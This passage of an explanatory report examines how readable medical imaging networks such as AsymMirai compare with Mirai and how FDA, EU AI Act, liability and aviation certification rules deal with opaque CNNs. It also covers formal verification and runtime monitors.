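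*VMRA-MaR* (2025), which builds on this work, gives the calculation. The program flips the feature maps of one breast so that they line up with those of the other. At each position it calculates

D = √Σ (L_c − R_c)²

where L_c and R_c are the activations of channel c on the two sides, and it looks for the largest value. If the activations are (3, 1) on the left and (0, 5) at the matching position on the right, D is 5. A radiologist can then look at that position in both breasts.

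Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models' AUCs, shown here with 95% confidence intervals.

| Cancer within | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) |
| 5 years | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) |

They conclude that asymmetry approximates Mirai's predictive power, but the loss of 0.05 in AUC is statistically significant and may matter in practice. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that, in a different group of women, Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a traditional clinical risk model. The loss from using the readable model could therefore be almost as large as Mirai's advantage over a traditional one, although figures from different patients are not strictly comparable. The loss was also uneven. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Mirai's AUC was 6 to 9% higher than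 AsymMirai's among African American women, so switching to the readable model would worsen predictions for them in particular.

AsymMirai did much better, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, in 183 patients for whom it highlighted the same tissue at repeated screenings. This is promising, but the group is a small part of the 81,824 patients in the study.

The asymmetry measure explains only part of Mirai's predictions. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 5-year breast cancer risk from mammogram data* gives correlations of 0.68 to 0.70 between AsymMirai's and Mirai's predictions and treats them as a sign of similar performance. Correlation measures how closely the predictions agree, not how accurate they are. A value of 0.7 means AsymMirai accounts for about half of the variation in Mirai's predictions (0.7² = 0.49).

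Donnelly told RSNA News that the model's predictions are based "solely on localized differences between her left and right breast tissue". But the model measures these differences in activations from the first part of Mirai, which is still unreadable. A radiologist can learn where the breasts differ most, but not whether the model responded to density, texture or how the breast was positioned in the machine.

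*Mammo-FM* applies the same design to the image-processing part of a foundation model. The new risk model learned partly from real cancer diagnoses and partly from Mirai's predictions. Those predictions give it more to learn from than a yes-or-no diagnosis for each woman, but it may also copy Mirai's mistakes.

### Have researchers tested whether these models are readable?

Le and colleagues found 486 studies that used prototypes in medical imaging and analysed 101 of them closely. Only 26 of the 101 show users parts of images or whole cases as explanations. The survey recommends testing such explanations at five levels:

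1. If the network also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, does switching the prototypes off change the prediction?
2. Does a prototype's similarity fall when the highlighted region is removed?
3. Does the prediction change when the prototype is removed?
4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

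A network can pass one of these tests and fail the next. For instance, a prototype may respond to exactly the region shown but have too little weight to affect the prediction much. Four of the 26 studies tested whether their explanations were faithful (levels 2 and 3), and none tested both levels.

Only two studies tested the explanations on people. One recruited a medical student and a person with no medical expertise, and the other, Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study, found no significant gain from the explanations. Le and colleagues selected many of the 101 studies because they introduced new methods, so these counts may not be typical of the field, but going by them, little evidence supports calling the designs readable.

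*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a CNN that was meant to be interpretable, built to diagnose a group of muscle diseases. It combines a ResNet-50 with a network that responds to local detail, and produces heatmaps as part of its design. When seven radiologists evaluated the heatmaps, the researchers still found gaps in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness.

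### When is a readable model a real alternative?

If the inputs are facts that doctors already record, a readable model is often an alternative to a network. The additive model for pneumonia was about as accurate as the networks and let experts find and correct dangerous patterns. A manufacturer that sells a black box for such a task should be able to show how the black box improves on a readable model.

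With images, much depends on whether a person can check what the CNN passes to the readable part. Suppose a CNN outlines the heart and the chest on an X-ray, and a program divides the heart's width by the chest's to judge whether the heart is enlarged. Nobody can tell how the CNN found the outlines, but a radiologist can see a wrong one and redraw it. If the CNN passes on named findings instead, they are almost as easy to check and correct when they are visible on the image, as consolidation usually is.

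Much of the opacity in prototype networks and AsymMirai is in the feature extractor, the CNN that produces the activations. These models offer more than a heatmap added afterwards, because the comparison they display is part of the calculation. But a radiologist cannot check a distance between two lists of activations, or correct it when it is wrong.

For some tasks, there may be no readable model that performs as well as the network. When a network predicts cancer from a mammogram that radiologists consider normal, there may be no visible finding for them to name, outline or correct. A hospital could instead use a traditional risk model based on a woman's age and family history, but it would probably be less accurate.

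## What do regulators and safety certifiers require of a network nobody can read?

When no readable model performs as well as a CNN, regulators must either keep the CNN off the market or find grounds other than readability for allowing it. Medical regulators have generally allowed such networks, requiring measured performance and a clearly stated purpose. Aviation authorities need much lower error rates and require much more than medical regulators do.

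### How the FDA authorises imaging software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Most AI devices belong to the middle of the FDA's three risk classes and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale in intended use, technology and test results. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route instead. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

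A company with a CNN that flags brain haemorrhages would show that its network has the same purpose as an existing haemorrhage detector, then test the network on head scans with known diagnoses. It would report the network's sensitivity and specificity and describe in general terms how the software works. This procedure does not require the company to explain why the network flagged a particular scan.

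The label limits what the company may claim. For software that flags urgent scans, federal regulations require the label to describe the intended patients and users, the compatible scanners, the test results, and the situations in which the software may fail. A hospital can use this information to judge whether its own patients resemble those in the tests, without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

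The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, which covered decisions up to 29 June. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 335 decisions dated 2025 and 80 dated 2019. Radiology accounts for about three quarters of the list (1,164 of 1,524 devices up to the end of March 2026), according to RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*. The FDA warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. The true number of AI devices is probably higher, because the agency finds them mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public documents.

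Authorisation is weak evidence that patients fare better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The other devices may still have been tested, since a manufacturer's tests on stored images would not appear in a trial register, and the FDA's public summaries leave out most of what manufacturers submit. Many clinicians have told researchers that they would accept a black box with proven results, but they would struggle to find such proof for most products on sale.

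The FDA also allows manufacturers to plan for changes to a network after authorisation. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future modifications and how it will test them. If it keeps to the plan, it does not need a new application for each one. The plan does not cover changes in the patients. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices counted for 2025 in one industry analysis had such a plan.

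### The American rule on reviewing the basis of a recommendation

American law does ask some software to show the basis for its recommendations, but only software that wants to avoid FDA regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal such as a heart tracing.
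2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A CNN that analyses X-rays fails the first condition, however good its explanations are, so a manufacturer cannot avoid FDA review by adding a heatmap. The fourth condition also does not stop the FDA from authorising a network without a heatmap.

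The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. In the guidance's examples, software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis can avoid the FDA's requirements, but if the same software finds the abnormalities in the image itself, it remains a regulated device.

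The guidance also indicates what a reviewable basis might be. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the general method (which can be machine learning), the data behind it and the validation results. The software should also flag missing or unusual data for each patient. Much of this is evidence about the software rather than the reasons for a particular output. But the FDA also wants recommendations to rest on information whose meaning the clinician can understand, such as a blood pressure reading rather than the brightness of one pixel.

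Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician would have no time to review anything. The FDA expects this time pressure to worsen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. For example, the agency does not plan to enforce its requirements on software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

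An opaque result can enter exempt software in one way. The FDA counts the output of a legally marketed detection program as medical information, which other software may use. A doctor could follow every step from "nodule present" to a recommended scan without being able to read the CNN that reported the nodule. This arrangement resembles a concept bottleneck model split across two products.

The 2026 version relaxed some rules. The FDA no longer plans to act against otherwise exempt software just because it gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Little has changed for software that reads images. Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that he did not expect much effect on traditional radiology AI.

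### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing opacity directly. *Recital 72* of its preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives the "opacity and complexity" of some AI systems as a reason for requiring transparency. The Act's main duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already need a safety assessment, including many medical devices. Annex III lists particular uses, such as biometric identification and the triage of emergency patients.

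The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". This wording suggests that a provider need not build such features. No case has settled the point, and a court could still decide that a system without them is not transparent enough to interpret.

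The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that this is enough, because the design of a system and the setting in which people use it also cause over-reliance. Their doubt fits the experiments in which heatmaps did not reduce radiologists' over-reliance on wrong advice.

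Patients get very little from the Act's right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives this right to people affected by decisions based on a high-risk system on the Annex III list, which excludes a CNN that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Even for listed systems, the deployer has to explain only the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A hospital could do this by stating that the software flagged a scan and a radiologist confirmed the finding, without knowing why the software flagged it.

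In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties, partly because technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the dates for Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date under the amended *Article 113*.

| Duty | Uses listed in Annex III | Medical devices under Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: information for deployers | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
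| Article 14: human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86: explanation for affected people | 2 August 2026 | does not apply |

Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, since the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed.

Many networks now in hospitals may never have to meet Articles 13 and 14. The Act covers a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Until then, European device law applies on its own, and it already requires manufacturers to evaluate a device clinically before selling it.

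In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to lift the high-risk duties for medical devices, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully within the Act. The July regulation still lets the Commission limit individual duties where device law already gives equal protection.

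The EU moved machinery, including camera-guided industrial machines, out of the group to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission now has to write corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028, so operators who work beside these machines will depend on rules that do not exist yet.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Authorisation does not determine who is liable if a patient is harmed. In the United States, courts generally judge doctors by the standard of care, which is what a competent colleague would have done in the same situation. A radiologist may therefore be liable for following a wrong output if a competent radiologist would have seen the error, or for rejecting a correct output that a competent radiologist would have acted on. Neither following the software's advice nor being unable to tell why it disagreed is a full defence.

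A rejected alert also leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can show to a jury. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University, mock jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had detected an abnormality that the radiologist missed than if the AI had missed it too. The teleradiologists who felt legally vulnerable when they overrode their haemorrhage software therefore had some reason for concern. This legal risk gives doctors a motive to follow software they distrust, or to prefer having none.

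Patients can also sue the manufacturer. In the US, premarket approval blocks many of these claims, but 510(k) clearance generally does not. A patient who claims that a CNN is defective may still find it hard to say what the defect is. A new European product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely, the court must presume that it exists unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer could therefore lose a case that it would have won if its network were easier to understand.

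Responsibility is easier to assign when no doctor reviews the result. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the autonomous eye-screening system IDx-DR, has said that the company takes responsibility for its diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. Few makers of software that only assists doctors have offered the same, so clinicians bear much of the risk for outputs they cannot examine. Some of their hesitation may be a reasonable response to this arrangement, which a better heatmap would not change.

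### Why a learned weight does not fit aviation's rules

Under DO-178C, the 2011 standard usually used to certify airborne software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement. For a requirement to warn the pilot when the landing gear is still up below 500 feet, a reviewer can find the line that compares the height with 500, the line that checks the gear, and the tests for both. The reviewer can also start from any line of code and look for the requirement it serves. Code that serves none has to be justified or removed.

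A CNN that finds runways in camera images could have a clear requirement, such as locating the runway's corners to within a certain distance. Its engineers could also trace the code that does its arithmetic. But they could not say which part of the requirement a weight of 0.0173 in the fortieth layer serves, because training adjusted that weight together with millions of others.

Certifiers also learn little from test coverage of a CNN. For the most critical software, tests have to exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition affects the outcome. A CNN's code is mostly a few short loops with a ReLU in them, and a single photograph can run nearly all of it. Tests could fully cover those loops without showing whether the network can find a runway in fog.

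Manufacturers also cannot rely on testing alone. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without such a failure. A runway detector that missed one runway in ten could not be the only thing guiding an aircraft to the ground, although a medical CNN with the same 90% sensitivity can be useful because radiologists also miss cancers.

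### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed learning assurance as a replacement for the missing link between requirements and weights. Engineers control and check the data and the training process, since these determine the weights. EASA explored the idea in 2020 with Daedalean, a Swiss company, using a CNN that guides landings by camera. For such a network, the process goes roughly as follows:

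1. Engineers define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network may work, such as the types of runway, the light, the weather and the angle of approach.
2. They show that the images cover this domain. With three kinds of light, four of weather and five ranges of distance, for instance, there are 60 combinations to fill.
3. They record how they trained the network and estimate how much worse it may do on new images.
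4. They test it on images kept out of training, including rare and difficult ones.
5. They test it again on the aircraft's own computer, where rounding or compression may have changed its outputs.

A reviewer can then ask which requirement each set of images serves, rather than which requirement each weight serves. The method would catch some of the faults found in medical networks. If developers had thought to include "patients without a chest drain" among the combinations their images had to cover, they would have noticed how few of their images of collapsed lungs showed such patients.

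EASA also asks for explanations and distinguishes between the people who need them. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need enough detail to find out why the system behaved as it did, including recorded data from the flight. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use in the time they have. During a landing, a pilot may only need to know that the network can no longer detect the runway and that its guidance is invalid. The perfusionists similarly wanted unobtrusive recommendations during surgery and explanations afterwards.

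These rules have been slow to arrive. EASA published guidance in 2024 for systems that assist people or work in a team with them. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications and took comments on them until February 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, began work in 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. The EU's July 2026 regulation requires new aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, aviation authorities keep their own procedures for certification and enforcement.

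### What mathematicians can prove about a network

Testing checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification can prove that a network meets a requirement for every input in a range. The small formula from earlier shows how:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 2. The differences x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives at most 2. Adding those two maximums gives a crude upper bound of 4 for y, which is too high to prove the requirement. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 2. If x2 is larger, the same argument applies with the inputs swapped. These two cases cover every input in the range, so the requirement is proved.

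In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford applied this idea to an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. The original design looked up its advice in tables of more than two gigabytes, which researchers had compressed into 45 small neural networks, none of them CNNs. Each network took five inputs, which were the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

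Every network had six hidden layers of 50 units, or 300 ReLUs in total, which can be switched on and off in about 2 × 10^90 combinations. The team's program, Reluplex, avoided checking most of these by splitting a ReLU into two cases only when it had to. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. For another requirement, it found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice, so engineers can see exactly which situation to fix. Some other checks ran out of time.

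| | One ACAS Xu network | All 45 networks | CNN with ten million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13,305 | 598,725 | 10,000,000 |
| Compared with one ACAS Xu network | 1 | 45 | about 750 |

The number of ReLUs matters more than the number of parameters, and the gap is wider in ReLUs. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 802,816 ReLUs.

Verification tools have improved greatly since then. In an annual competition for such tools, α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It calculates bounds for many units at once on graphics processors and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. The competition has included VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer rules out verifying a CNN.

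However, the requirements that these tools can check for large image networks are much weaker than those for ACAS Xu. A typical one is that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. If each pixel in a 224 × 224 greyscale X-ray can move by one grey level in either direction, the number of possible images has nearly 24,000 digits. A proof can cover all of them, but a radiologist would see them as the same X-ray. The proof does not cover an X-ray of the same patient with a chest drain, or of the next patient.

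The obstacle is again that a CNN's inputs are pixels. An engineer can express "another aircraft is straight ahead" as limits on distance and angle, but nobody can express "this image contains a runway" or "this lung has collapsed" as limits on pixel values. If anyone could, CNNs would be less necessary. Faster tools will therefore help only where someone can state precisely what the network should do.

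### Monitors that do not need to understand the network

Engineers can also leave the network unexplained and limit what it can do. A runtime monitor is a separate program, usually simple enough to certify in the conventional way, that checks each output before the machine acts on it. If a CNN steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera, a monitor could compare the CNN's estimate of the aircraft's position with the satellite navigation position and apply the brakes if they differ by more than a few metres. Such a monitor would have helped Pomerleau at the bridge if his Humvee had had a second way of locating the road.

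Google has used this approach in industrial control, with a system it described in 2018 that lets neural networks run the cooling of its data centres. Every five minutes, the networks take in readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence options and recommends the best of those that meet the operators' safety limits. The data centre's control system then checks these settings against its own limits before applying them. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, and conventional rules take over if a check fails. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. These networks do not read images, and an overheated server is less serious than a crash, but nobody had to understand the networks' parameters to keep temperatures within limits.

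The four approaches rely on different substitutes for understanding:

| Field | Evidence | Limits on use | Independent check | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US imaging software | accuracy tests and comparison with an earlier product | intended use on the label | usually the clinician's own reading | the clinician decides, except with autonomous systems |
| EU medical devices from August 2028 | clinical evaluation and stated accuracy | intended purpose in the instructions | usually the clinician's own reading | a trained person can override or stop the system |
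| Civil aviation, as EASA proposes | checks on data, training and the finished network | operational design domain | monitors or backup systems where the risk requires them | depends on how much authority the system has |
| Google's data-centre cooling | measured savings and predictions | operators' safety limits | the local control system | operators can switch the AI off |

Only the medical fields rely on one person, the clinician, as both the independent check and the human control. This is partly unavoidable. A thermometer shows within minutes whether a cooling decision was wrong, and satellite navigation gives an aircraft's position without using the camera. But a radiologist reviewing a CNN's output usually has the same image the CNN had, and the biopsy or next screening round that could prove either of them wrong may be weeks or years away.
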